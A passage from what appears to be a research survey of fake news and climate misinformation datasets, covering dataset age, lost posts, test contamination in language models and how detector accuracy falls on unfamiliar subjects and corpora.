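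The programs had trouble recognising refutations. They identified between 5% and 68% of the refuting abstracts, and one mistook 39% of them for support, an error that in practice would present misinformation as supported. The highest F1 score among the 2026 entries was 0.74, from a team that prompted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without giving it any examples. The team also tried fine-tuning DeBERTa but got worse results.

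### Whole articles

Climate articles with truth labels are much harder to find than climate claims. *You are right. I am ALARMED* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) collects articles from organisations that campaign against action on climate change. It describes them as articles with known misinformation, so the collection lacks accurate articles for a detector to learn from. If accurate articles were added from ordinary newspapers, the detector could learn to recognise the publishers, as it can with ISOT.

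PolyNarrative has news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine, with labels for the narratives in each. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) used its English climate articles, which average about 500 words. There were very few of these, 56 according to the paper's text but 17 according to its table. PolyNarrative's labels, like those in CARDS, identify what an article argues, not whether its facts are right.

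The 92 articles reviewed on Climate Feedback are closer to what a researcher would need, but the dataset built from them labels short segments. Climate change is only one of several subjects in MultiDis. None of these collections offers a large set of climate articles individually checked and labelled true or false.

### Pollution, wildfires, energy and other subjects

Labelled datasets on other environmental subjects are even scarcer. The work described here includes no equivalent of Climate-FEVER for pollution, biodiversity or chemicals, though smaller or less widely cited datasets may exist.

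The closest thing to a wildfire misinformation dataset is a set of Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used posts that blamed the fires on arson and claimed there had been more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a language model on the posts to see which false claims it would repeat, and did not build a detector. The posts all make related claims, so training a detector on them would do little to help it recognise other wildfire rumours.

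Energy appears mainly in connection with climate change. The Climate Obstruction dataset contains social media advertisements from oil and gas companies. Its seven labels cover themes such as a company's work in local communities and its leadership in clean energy. The labels do not indicate whether an advertisement's claims are true, and an advertisement can mislead even if they are. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) describes another dataset, Environmental Claims, as a collection of companies' statements about the climate.

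### What happens when a detector meets unfamiliar climate text

Diggelmann and colleagues tested whether a program trained on FEVER could handle real climate claims. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to read a claim with its five evidence sentences and choose "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". They removed the disputed claims from Climate-FEVER because FEVER has none. The program was 77.7% accurate on FEVER but only 38.8% on Climate-FEVER. They call the Climate-FEVER result slightly better than chance, but always answering "supports" would have been right 47% of the time.

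Based on the reported precision and recall, the program answered "not enough information" for about 1,016 of the 1,382 claims and "supports" for only about 88, although 655 were supported. (These counts assume that the paper's results table has the rows for these two labels swapped, because the numbers otherwise don't match the reported accuracy.) Real claims often make several assertions, and a Wikipedia sentence may address only one of them. In Climate-FEVER, one partly relevant sentence can be enough for the label "supports", but the program was trained on simpler claims, each of which a single sentence could fully confirm. The low agreement between annotators also limits how well any program could do.

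Training on climate claims probably helps, but the available scores are not directly comparable. *ClimateBert* (2021) cites an F1 score of 0.72 for a model trained on Climate-FEVER without the evidence sentences that gave too little information. Removing them makes the task easier because it eliminates the label that the FEVER program overused. *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (2023) covers 11 fact-checking datasets, including Climate-FEVER. It trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, with either no examples or a few from the new dataset. A few examples improved the results substantially, and the results also depended on training set size, evidence length and claim type.

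CARDS has been used to test transfer to a different type of text on the same subject. In *Augmented CARDS*, Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) applied the original detector to tweets labelled by climate experts. They then built a new detector, trained partly on tweets, that first decides whether a text is contrarian and then identifies which claim it makes.

| Task | Text tested | F1, original CARDS | F1, Augmented CARDS |
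|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text contrarian? | Blogs and think tanks | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Is the text contrarian? | Tweets | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Which claim does it make? | Blogs and think tanks | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Which claim does it make? | Tweets | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The original detector was trained only on contrarian websites, so its training data had few examples of how people who accept climate science write about it. Conspiracy theories and attacks on people are also much more common on Twitter than on those websites. The original detector had no separate label for conspiracy theories, and its score for them counts as zero in the average. Leaving out that label raises the average only from 0.44 to 0.46, so the missing label explains little of the fall.

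This result matters for datasets that a detector has labelled. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, trained a classifier on QuotaClimat, a set of 6,091 statements sorted by type of climate misinformation, and used it to label comments from ClimateDisc, a collection of 116,256 comments on TikTok videos. They checked its labels in several ways, including having two people label 100 comments, which is less than one in a thousand. If the classifier makes the kind of errors that CARDS made on tweets, a detector trained on the TikTok labels will learn those errors too. ClimateMist is safer in this respect because researchers can restrict a test to the part annotated by humans. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) describes it as a collection of 146,000 tweets with 5,000 human annotations.

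Neither the FEVER test nor the CARDS test used a detector trained on political or celebrity news. It is still unknown whether a detector trained on ISOT or GossipCop would work on climate articles. Testing this properly would first require climate articles with reliable truth labels.

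## How old the datasets are and what has been lost since they were made

Climate-FEVER has no recorded dates, so the dataset doesn't show when its claims first appeared. Most of the material in the dated corpora comes from two periods, the 2016 US presidential election and the first year or so of the COVID-19 pandemic. The periods in the table are mainly from the catalogue by Thibault and colleagues and the list of ten corpora that Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested. Those for FakeHealth and PUBHEALTH are from the papers that introduced them.

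| Subject | Corpus | Published | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | LIAR | 2017 | 2007 to 2016 |
| Politics | Horne and Adali's articles | 2017 | February to November 2016 |
| Politics | ISOT | 2017–18 | 2016 to 2017 |
| Politics | FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact half | 2018 | 2007 to 2016 |
| Politics | LIAR-New | 2023 | October 2021 to November 2022 |
| Politics | TruthSeeker2023 | 2023 | 2009 to 2022 |
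| Celebrities | Celebrity | 2017 | 2016 to 2017 |
| Celebrities | FakeNewsNet, GossipCop half | 2018 | Not given |
| Health | FakeHealth | 2020 | From December 2009 |
| Health | PUBHEALTH | 2020 | 1995 to May 2020 |
| Health | CoAID | 2020 | December 2019 to September 2020 |
| Health | ReCOVery | 2020 | January to May 2020 |
| Health | FakeCovid | 2020 | January to July 2020 |
| Health | ANTi-Vax | 2022 | December 2020 to July 2021 |
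| Health | Med-MMHL | 2023 | January 2022 to May 2023 |
| Environment | Climate-FEVER | 2020 | Not given |

Thibault and colleagues' catalogue gives dates for 39 of its 75 datasets. Five political collections fall entirely within 2016 and 2017, and one of them, BuzzFeedNews, covers only nine days in September 2016. All 12 dated collections on COVID-19 or its vaccines include material from 2020, and 11 of them end by July 2021. The newest dated material, in the Fake News Elections collection, ends in October 2023.

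The catalogue gives no dates for the other 36 datasets, which include half of the 36 claim datasets. Only a small fraction of the datasets give a date for each item, which is more useful than a period for the whole collection. Without item dates, a researcher cannot train a detector on earlier items and test it on later ones, or check whether a claim was true when someone made it.

### Testing on later news

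A random split can put versions of the same rumour in both the training and test sets, as with TruthSeeker2023. A chronological split avoids some of this by using the earliest items for training and the latest for testing. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) includes a chronological split in its task definition. Each training item has a text, a label and a date, and the detector has to classify items newer than all the training items.

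*It's about Time* (2023) compared random and chronological splits on four collections of rumours, including Twitter15, Twitter16 and a set of 4,664 Chinese posts from Weibo. The random splits significantly overestimated how well the detectors would do on later posts. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) recommends training on older posts and testing on newer ones, as well as the reverse. It also suggests removing any test rumour that resembles one in the training set.

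The direction does matter for language models in general. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) trained models on text from one year and tested them on text from another. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) adjusts for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. After this adjustment, predictions were worse when the training and test years were further apart, and when the training year came first. The training year always comes first for a detector in use, because its training data is older than the news it classifies. *Temporal Generalization* (2025), whose tasks included summarising and tagging news, similarly found a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. Neither paper tested fake news detection,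 so they do not show how much accuracy a detector would lose.

Misinformation may change faster than other text because some of its writers are trying to avoid detection. *FakeSpotter* (2026) compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. It adds that people want information about new events before much reliable information exists, which leaves room for false stories unlike any in the training data. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers it as a reason for its design, not as a measured result.

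The proportion of false items can also change. After ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, PolitiFact rated 54% of statements "false" and another 18% "pants on fire", according to *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023). These figures are close to those for LIAR-New and far above those for LIAR. ChatGPT's own ratings changed much less. It rated 58% of the earlier statements true or mostly true, and 53% of the later ones.

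A change in the share of fake statements can raise a detector's accuracy without any improvement in the detector. A detector that catches 90% of fake statements but correctly labels only 50% of real ones would be 68% accurate on LIAR's training set, where 44% of statements are fake when its labels are grouped into fake and real in the usual way. It would be 84% accurate on LIAR-New, where 85% are fake.

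This may help explain why *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate on PolitiFact's later statements, with no sudden drop after the models' training data ended. Both models were over 90% accurate on "pants on fire" statements, so a growing share of these would have raised their overall accuracy.

Other comparisons of older and newer claims have conflicting results. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o was 70.1% accurate on items from before 2024 and 48.7% on the newest items. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which used claims in several languages, GPT-4o was 72.6% accurate on claims from before its training cutoff and 80.5% on later ones. The older and newer claims may also differ in subject, difficulty and the share that are false, so neither result isolates the effect of time.

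### Missing posts and web pages

Because of Twitter's rules, some tweet datasets, like the Twitter part of FakeNewsNet, contain only each tweet's numeric identifier, not its text. To recover the text, a user runs a program that sends the identifiers to the platform, which returns the text, author and date of every tweet that is still public. It returns no text if the author has deleted the tweet or made the account private, or if the platform has suspended the account.

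This works only on the platform's terms, and X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for researchers in 2023. When Thibault and colleagues wanted to run GPT-4 on their 36 claim datasets, X's limits prevented them from retrieving seven that were collections of tweets. ANTi-Vax was probably one of the seven, because their keyword test excluded datasets that contain only identifiers and they report no keyword result for it. Its labels are of little use without the tweets, but the first digits of an identifier still show roughly when a tweet was posted.

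Articles disappear too, but the loss is hard to measure without a reliable original count. For example, the FakeNewsNet paper gives two different counts of fake GossipCop stories, and the number that one team recovered in 2020 was 96% of one count and 85% of the other.

Uneven losses also change the balance of a dataset. If a collection started with 5,000 fake and 5,000 real posts and lost 40% of the fake ones but only 15% of the real ones, it would have 3,000 fake and 4,250 real posts left. A detector that always answered "real" would then be right 59% of the time instead of 50%. Fake posts are likely to be lost at a higher rate on social networks that remove false posts.

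Saving an archived copy of each page reduces the problem. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, stores the original and archived addresses of each piece of evidence. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) used 3,010 of its claims and could not read the fact-checker's article for 66 of them (about 2%). Publication dates were much harder to recover. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, 40% had a trustworthy date on the page or in its address, 40% had only the date of the archived copy, and 19% had no date.

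Entire datasets can also become unavailable. Thibault and colleagues left out the BS Detector dataset because it was no longer public. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent dataset, TripleFact, never became public because of copyright. Its own dataset, also called LiveFact, keeps only the titles, publishers and dates of the web pages it uses as evidence. This respects copyright, but anyone who wants the full text needs the pages to stay online.

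### Test items in a language model's training data

An old dataset has had years to spread across the web, where companies collect training data for language models. Xu and colleagues think modern models were probably trained on LIAR and FakeNewsNet. Dell'Oglio and colleagues could not control for this in their tests.

The simplest test of whether a model is relying on memorized verdicts compares its scores on claims from before and after its training cutoff, but the conflicting results above show that this method is weak. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each claim separately, including one that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep.

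1. They asked the model to write a fact-checking article about the claim from memory. For the walrus, it correctly recalled that Scarborough had cancelled its display in December 2022.
2. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the individual pieces of evidence from this article and from the human fact-checker's article.
3. A program paired the pieces so that the total similarity was as high as possible, using each piece only once.
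4. They divided the total by the number of pieces in the human article.

If the human article has four pieces of evidence and the model's article matches three of them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4/4, or 0.6. Two of the three similarity measures used 0.6 as the threshold because it agreed best with human judgements on 180 claims. The agreement was 76% for one measure and 82% for the other, so some individual claims will be misclassified.

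He and colleagues ran this test on a part of AVeriTeC with no claims later than October 2020, and on 901 claims that fact-checkers published in the last three months of 2025. The newer claims had lower scores for all six models, but 17% to 29% of them, depending on the model, still exceeded the threshold on all three measures.

In the cases He and colleagues examined, new fact-checks concerned older facts. The walrus story was three years old when its fact-check appeared. The claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028 was new, but a model could reject it using two older facts, his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators.

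The six models then checked the 901 claims using web searches. All of them did better on the claims they already had evidence for. The largest difference in macro F1 was 11.3 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash, while the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Some of the advantage may be because claims about well-documented facts are easier for anyone to check. He and colleagues found that the two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, but they could still differ in difficulty. On the 154 claims that no model had enough evidence for, every model's macro F1 was below 56%.

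Another method is to hide names and dates. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then asked again after replacing dates and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and the model answered "false" more often. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%.

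Claims without names are also harder to judge, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before almost all the events in question. That model accepted more true claims when the names were hidden, and they concluded that Qwen3-14B had mostly been relying on memorized outcomes. However, GPT-2-XL was a weak comparison. Its accuracy with the names visible was 61%, below the 68% from always answering "false". Because it could barely judge the original claims, its results are little evidence of how much harder they become without names. Some of the altered claims were also nonsense. The software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so a true claim about a Russian vaccine became one about a vaccine "to fight [PERSON_1]".

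Xu and colleagues replace the names in both the claim and the evidence with invented ones, so the model can still check the claim against the evidence. They then multiply the fall in accuracy by the share of verdicts that change. If accuracy fell from 80% to 72% and 15% of the verdicts changed, the score would be 0.08 × 0.15 × 100, or 1.2. A model that relied only on the evidence would score close to zero.

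### Evidence from after the claim

A model that can search the web has another advantage on old claims, because it can find pages published after people first had to judge those claims. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim until May 2021, when it began to allow them because scientists and journalists were taking the idea more seriously.

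They measured the effect by giving Qwen3-14B either all the evidence in AVeriTeC or only the evidence they could show existed by the date of the claim. Its accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier evidence. For more than half of the claims, they found no evidence they could date that early, so the model had none to use. For claims with some earlier evidence, the gap was 3.1 points. Even that may be too high, because they also excluded pages they could not date. There was almost no gap on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, because most of its evidence was older than the claims.

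LiveFact tests this kind of early uncertainty. It has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, with separate sets of evidence from three days before each event, the day itself and three days after. Reviewers decided that 84% of the claims could not be judged from the earliest set. Most older datasets have only one label per claim, so a detector gets no credit for recognising that it is too early to tell.

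### Where new labels could come from

Fact-checkers still produce new labels, mostly for politics and general news. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) collected 25,224 claims from PolitiFact's archive, which then covered 2007 to October 2024. The collection is nearly twice the size of LIAR and averages about 1,450 claims a year.

Searching more broadly, He and colleagues collected 901 English claims from organisations that had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, leaving out duplicates and badly worded claims. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to collect as many claims as LIAR has. Few of the new claims are likely to be true. Fact-checkers had confirmed only 19 of the 154 for which no model had enough evidence.

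The supply of fact-checks also depends on who pays for them. Facebook's owner, Meta, had paid fact-checkers to review posts since 2016. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. PolitiFact was one of Meta's partners, so the mix of statements PolitiFact checks may change again. The sources for FakeHealth and the GossipCop half of FakeNewsNet have closed, so new health and celebrity labels would have to come from other organisations, which may use different rules.

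Language models can produce new test items more quickly. For LiveFact, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote real, fake and ambiguous claims based on recent news, and people then checked them. Xu and colleagues plan to do this every month. The claims are recent and the labels fairly reliable, but a model invented the falsehoods, as in COVID-Fact, so they may differ from those that people spread.

### What old datasets are still good for

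Old datasets remain useful for comparing detection methods, because researchers can test a new method on the same items as earlier ones. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* tests its method on the PolitiFact and GossipCop halves of FakeNewsNet and on a newer dataset. Trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the other, the method outperformed those it was compared with on GossipCop and the newer dataset but came slightly behind an existing method on PolitiFact, a difference that testing on the newer dataset alone would not have shown.

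Such comparisons are fairest between models whose training data could not have included the test items. BERT dates from 2018, so its original training data cannot include the COVID-19 claims in CoAID. Two recent language models may have been trained on different amounts of the same dataset, and this can change which one appears better. In He and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro F1 on the claims that each model already had evidence for, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on the rest.

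Old labels can also help when an old claim returns. He and colleagues' results suggest that many new fact-checks concern older facts, but their figure of 17% to 29% is not the share of claims that recur, because their test detects whether a model knows the relevant evidence and would count a new claim about an old law. Accurate stories also come back, and *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that a story's return is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of misinformation.

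When a claim returns, a program can look up the earlier fact-check instead of being trained on it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* found that current models perform well when given a database of fact-checks. A dataset that includes the fact-checkers' explanations, such as LIAR-PLUS, could be used this way even if its statements are too old to train a good detector. The program would still need the date of each verdict. For example, one of He and colleagues' claims was that everyone over 60 in Britain can get a free television licence, and a fact-check of that claim is correct only until the rules change.

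## How far accuracy falls when a detector meets an unfamiliar subject

Detectors that are right 75% to 85% of the time on held-out items from their own corpus are typically right only 50% to 60% of the time on another corpus. Guessing would score about 50% on most of these corpora, so very little of what the detectors learn carries over. But most tests change the length of the texts, their sources and the labelling method along with the subject. In the few tests that change only the subject, accuracy falls much less and sometimes not at all.

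### Between celebrity gossip and crowd workers' fakes

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained a detector on each of their two corpora, Celebrity and FakeNewsAMT, and tested it on the other. The detector was a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, learns one weight for each feature of a text. The features were counts of words and word pairs, punctuation, grammatical patterns, readability measures, and the share of words in each category of LIWC, a dictionary that groups words by grammatical function and psychological meaning. For the in-domain scores, the team split each corpus into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

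With all the features, the detector was 74% accurate when trained and tested on FakeNewsAMT. When it was trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity, it was 51% accurate because it labelled almost everything real. Its F1 score for fake articles was 0.08, which means it caught only about 4 of the 100 fakes. The detector trained on Celebrity fell from 73% accuracy on that dataset to 56% on FakeNewsAMT, where it caught about 39% of the fakes.

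A smaller set of features transferred better. A detector using only the LIWC categories scored 61% when trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity, and 60% in reverse, although these features did worse than the full set within each corpus (70% and 67%). The readability measures were no better than chance within Celebrity, yet a detector trained on Celebrity with those measures scored 61% on FakeNewsAMT. A transfer score of about 60% is therefore weak evidence that a detector learned anything about false news from its training corpus.

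Two later detectors did much better within FakeNewsAMT but only slightly better on Celebrity. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Saikh, De and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network based on ELMo, a language model released shortly before BERT. *SGG* (Gautam and Jerripothula, 2020) used a random forest whose features included the writing errors Grammarly found in each article and in a paraphrase of it.

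| Detector | Within FakeNewsAMT | From FakeNewsAMT to Celebrity | Within Celebrity | From Celebrity to FakeNewsAMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (Pérez-Rosas and colleagues) | 74% | 51% | 73% | 56% |
| ELMo network (Saikh and colleagues) | 83% | 54% | 79% | 69% |
| Random forest (Gautam and Jerripothula) | 95% | 56% | 78% | 70% |

*Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2022) reports losses of 39% and 8%. The transfer scores in the last row of the table are based on these figures, treated as percentage points. Hoy and Koulouri describe one of the two corpora as political, but it is FakeNewsAMT, which covers six subjects.

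Accuracy rose by 21 points within FakeNewsAMT from the first detector to the third, but by only 5 on Celebrity. Gautam and Jerripothula describe their method as more robust than earlier ones, but it beat the ELMo network by less than two points in either direction. The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses the smaller preprint version of Celebrity.

### Changing only the subject

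The effect of subject on accuracy is easier to isolate with FakeNewsAMT, because its texts on all six subjects have the same origin and similar lengths. Pérez-Rosas et al. and Saikh et al. each trained a detector on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

| Subject left out | Readability only | LIWC only | All features | ELMo network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 90% | 62% | 80% | 89% |
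| Education | 84% | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| Business | 53% | 76% | 85% | 79% |
| Sports | 51% | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Politics | 91% | 73% | 75% | 89% |
| Entertainment | 61% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Average | 72% | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Within the whole corpus | 78% | 70% | 74% | 83% |

Accuracy ranges from 51% to 91%, depending on the subject and the features. Readability features worked very well in politics and technology but were almost useless in sports and business, where the detector labelled most of the real stories fake. Each test used only 80 texts, so each score could easily be off by nine or ten points, and the ranking of the subjects is not very reliable.

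On average, though, an unfamiliar subject made little difference. The LIWC detector and the ELMo network did as well on a new subject as on a random sample from the whole corpus, and the detector with all the features did six points better. This gain probably comes from how FakeNewsAMT pairs its texts. A random split often puts a real story in the training set and its fake version in the test set, and the names and other words they share push the detector towards the wrong label. Leaving out a whole subject keeps the pairs together. The random-split baseline of 74% may therefore be too low, and the new subject may have slightly lowered the detector's accuracy.

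Saikh and colleagues also trained and tested the ELMo network on each subject separately. Its average accuracy was 69%, compared with 83% when it was trained on the other five subjects. The single-subject versions had fewer than 80 training texts, while the others had 400. In this corpus, the amount of training data mattered more than whether it covered the right subject.

Entertainment provides the clearest comparison. The detector that used all the features was 75% accurate on FakeNewsAMT's entertainment stories without training on any entertainment texts. It was 51% accurate on Celebrity, which is also about entertainment, even though its training data in this test included 80 entertainment texts. Subject can't explain that gap, but other differences between the two corpora could.

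Tests on FakeNewsAMT may also underestimate how much accuracy falls on an unfamiliar subject. Crowd workers wrote its fake articles and journalists wrote its legitimate ones, so a detector could learn to tell the two groups of writers apart, which would work on any subject. A detector trained on real political hoaxes might lose more accuracy when it meets real health hoaxes.

### Four corpora tested against one another

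One might expect writing style to carry over between corpora better than vocabulary does. Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019), in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, tested this with 279 features such as readability, the share of past-tense verbs and the complexity of the sentences. They used four corpora:

- FakeNewsAMT.
- LIAR, with "true" statements as real and "false" and "pants on fire" statements as fake. They left out the three middle ratings.
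- A set of 20,800 articles from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The fake articles came from websites on a list of unreliable sources.
- A BuzzFeed set of 91 popular fake stories from Facebook and 91 real articles.

They trained four kinds of classifier on each corpus and tested them on all four corpora. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four kinds of classifier, with in-domain results in bold.

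| Training corpus | Tested on FakeNewsAMT | Tested on LIAR | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on BuzzFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsAMT | **71%** | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| LIAR | 53% | **61%** | 55% | 55% |
| Kaggle | 48% | 60% | **97%** | 35% |
| BuzzFeed | 57% | 53% | 58% | **72%** |

Accuracy averages 75% across all the in-domain tests and 53% across all the cross-domain tests. Janicka and colleagues describe the loss as 20%. Even a relatively high cross-domain score can be slightly worse than always answering "fake". Training on Kaggle and testing on LIAR gave 60% accuracy, but 63% of the LIAR statements in this test were fake.

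Detectors trained on the Kaggle corpus were almost perfect on it but between 31% and 40% accurate on BuzzFeed, depending on the classifier. Half of the BuzzFeed articles are fake, so these scores are well below chance. The detectors had apparently learned to associate real news with features that were more common in BuzzFeed's fake articles than in its real ones. Swapped labels are a less likely explanation, since detectors trained on BuzzFeed scored above 50% on Kaggle.

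One classifier, a linear support vector machine trained on LIAR, was more accurate on Kaggle (78.5%) than on LIAR (63.6%). This is surprising because LIAR consists of single statements, while the Kaggle articles average roughly 30 to 40 sentences. The other three classifiers trained on LIAR scored between 46% and 49% on Kaggle, and Janicka and colleagues don't explain the exception. This one result doesn't show that LIAR is good training data for detecting fake articles, particularly as the classifier was no more accurate on LIAR than always answering "fake" would have been.

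XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, was the most accurate classifier in-domain but transferred worse than the simpler linear support vector machine. Its average accuracy fell from 80% in-domain to 51% on unfamiliar subjects, while the support vector machine's fell from 74% to 56%, or to 54% without the exceptional result. Most papers choose a method by its in-domain score, which here would have meant choosing XGBoost.

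In a follow-up, *Towards universal methods for fake news detection*, Pszona, Janicka and colleagues (2022) added ISOT as a fifth corpus and again found that accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar subjects. The best remedy they tried improved cross-domain results by only 4% on average.

### Political news from the same period

Hoy and Koulouri kept the subject and period roughly constant by choosing four datasets of mostly political articles, all with a strong focus on the 2016 US presidential election: ISOT, two collections from Kaggle, and a version of FakeNewsNet with 422 articles from PolitiFact and BuzzFeed. They left out satire and checked for articles that appeared in more than one dataset. For each dataset, they trained 30 detectors by combining five ways of representing text with six kinds of classifier.

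| Training dataset | Average in-domain accuracy | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet | 54% | 54% |

The FakeNewsNet detectors were barely better than chance on their own dataset, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The other detectors lost between 34 and 54 points. If these figures are right, a detector can fail completely on articles about the same election it was trained on.

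The figures are probably too pessimistic, however, because Hoy and Koulouri seem to have reversed the labels of the Kaggle competition dataset. They count 10,413 true and 10,387 fake articles, while Janicka and colleagues, who used the same dataset, count 10,387 true and 10,413 fake. The count by Pszona and colleagues, who removed articles in other languages, also fits Janicka and colleagues' version. The words that pushed Hoy and Koulouri's detector towards "fake" also include "Mr" and "Ms", which are more typical of formal newspapers than of hoax sites.

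Correcting the labels would raise the average from 36% to 64% and cut that dataset's loss from 54 points to 26. The averages for the other three datasets would also change, since each includes a test on the mislabelled one. ISOT would almost certainly still have a large loss, because its detectors would need close to 100% accuracy on all three other datasets to avoid one.

Hoy and Koulouri also describe an earlier test in which the range of subjects changed. It used ISOT and the Combined Corpus, which has 79,548 articles on politics, health care, sports and entertainment. Detectors were over 90% accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset. Accuracy fell by about 25% when detectors trained on ISOT were tested on the Combined Corpus, and by about 15% in the other direction. These losses may be smaller than in other tests because the Combined Corpus draws on older datasets, which Hoy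 and Koulouri suspect may include ISOT.

### Twelve methods on ten datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence, comparing nine trained methods, from logistic regression to DeBERTa, and three prompted language models on ten English datasets. They label their scores F1, but the recall figures in their supplement show that the scores equal accuracy. A suitable baseline is therefore the accuracy of always predicting a dataset's more common label.

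In one experiment, each method was trained on the whole of one dataset and tested on each of the other nine. Repeating this for all ten datasets gave 90 results per method. DeBERTa's median accuracy fell from 86.5% in-domain to 53.5% across datasets. Logistic regression on word frequencies, a much simpler method, fell from 76.5% to 52%, so DeBERTa's lead over it shrank from 10 points to 1.5.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues grouped these results by type of text, but their averages give little support to their conclusion that moving between news articles and shorter texts is a major barrier. DeBERTa scored about 57% when trained on one article dataset and tested on another, 52% between datasets of other kinds, and 53% to 55% when the type of text changed. These differences are small whether the table's columns are training or test datasets, which the paper leaves unclear. According to the caption,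 they are training datasets, but the discussion sometimes treats them as test datasets, and the language models' figures make sense only if they are test datasets.

Another experiment, a leave-one-dataset-out test, gave the detectors much more varied training data. Each method trained on nine datasets and then classified the tenth. The table compares DeBERTa's results with its in-domain scores and with the results of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, which received instructions but no examples.

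| Dataset left out | Subject | Always the more common label | DeBERTa, trained on this dataset | DeBERTa, trained on the other nine | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Celebrities | 50% | 82% | 65% | 82% |
| "Infodemic" posts | COVID-19 | 52% | 97% | 60% | 83% |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact half | US politics | 64% | 86% | 67% | 79% |
| LIAR-PLUS | US politics | 56% | 63% | 45% | 58% |
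| ISOT | Mostly politics | 52% | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| Horne and Adali's articles | US politics | 62% | 95% | 74% | 72% |
| FakeVsSatire | US politics | 58% | 78% | 60% | 52% |
| FA-KES | War in Syria | 53% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| Cidii | Islamic issues | 58% | 97% | 44% | 92% |
| NDF | Notre-Dame fire | 61% | 87% | 47% | 83% |
| Average | | 57% | 83% | 60% | 73% |

DeBERTa's average accuracy fell by 23 points to 60%, a drop about the same as in Janicka and colleagues' much simpler tests seven years earlier. That was barely above the 57% from always giving the more common label, and DeBERTa scored below that baseline on four of the datasets. MERMAID, a method designed for transfer, did somewhat better, with a median of 64.5% against DeBERTa's 60%.

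When DeBERTa failed, it usually labelled real items fake, including 95% of the real statements in LIAR-PLUS and 63% of the real posts about COVID-19. The detector that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues applied to the Celebrity dataset made the opposite mistake, labelling fake items real. A detector may therefore miss nearly all the misinformation in a new corpus or flag nearly everything as fake, and its in-domain score does not predict which will happen.

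The table does not isolate the effect of subject. DeBERTa lost only 17 points on Celebrity, although no other dataset is about celebrities. It lost 19 on the PolitiFact articles, although its training data included LIAR-PLUS, which uses the same fact-checker, and three other sets of mostly political articles. The three largest losses, of 37 to 53 points, were on the datasets about COVID-19, Islamic issues and the Notre-Dame fire. No other dataset covers these subjects, but these three are also the only ones that contain social media posts, apart from any quoted in LIAR-PLUS. Either the unfamiliar subjects or the posts could explain the losses. None of the ten datasets is about the environment.

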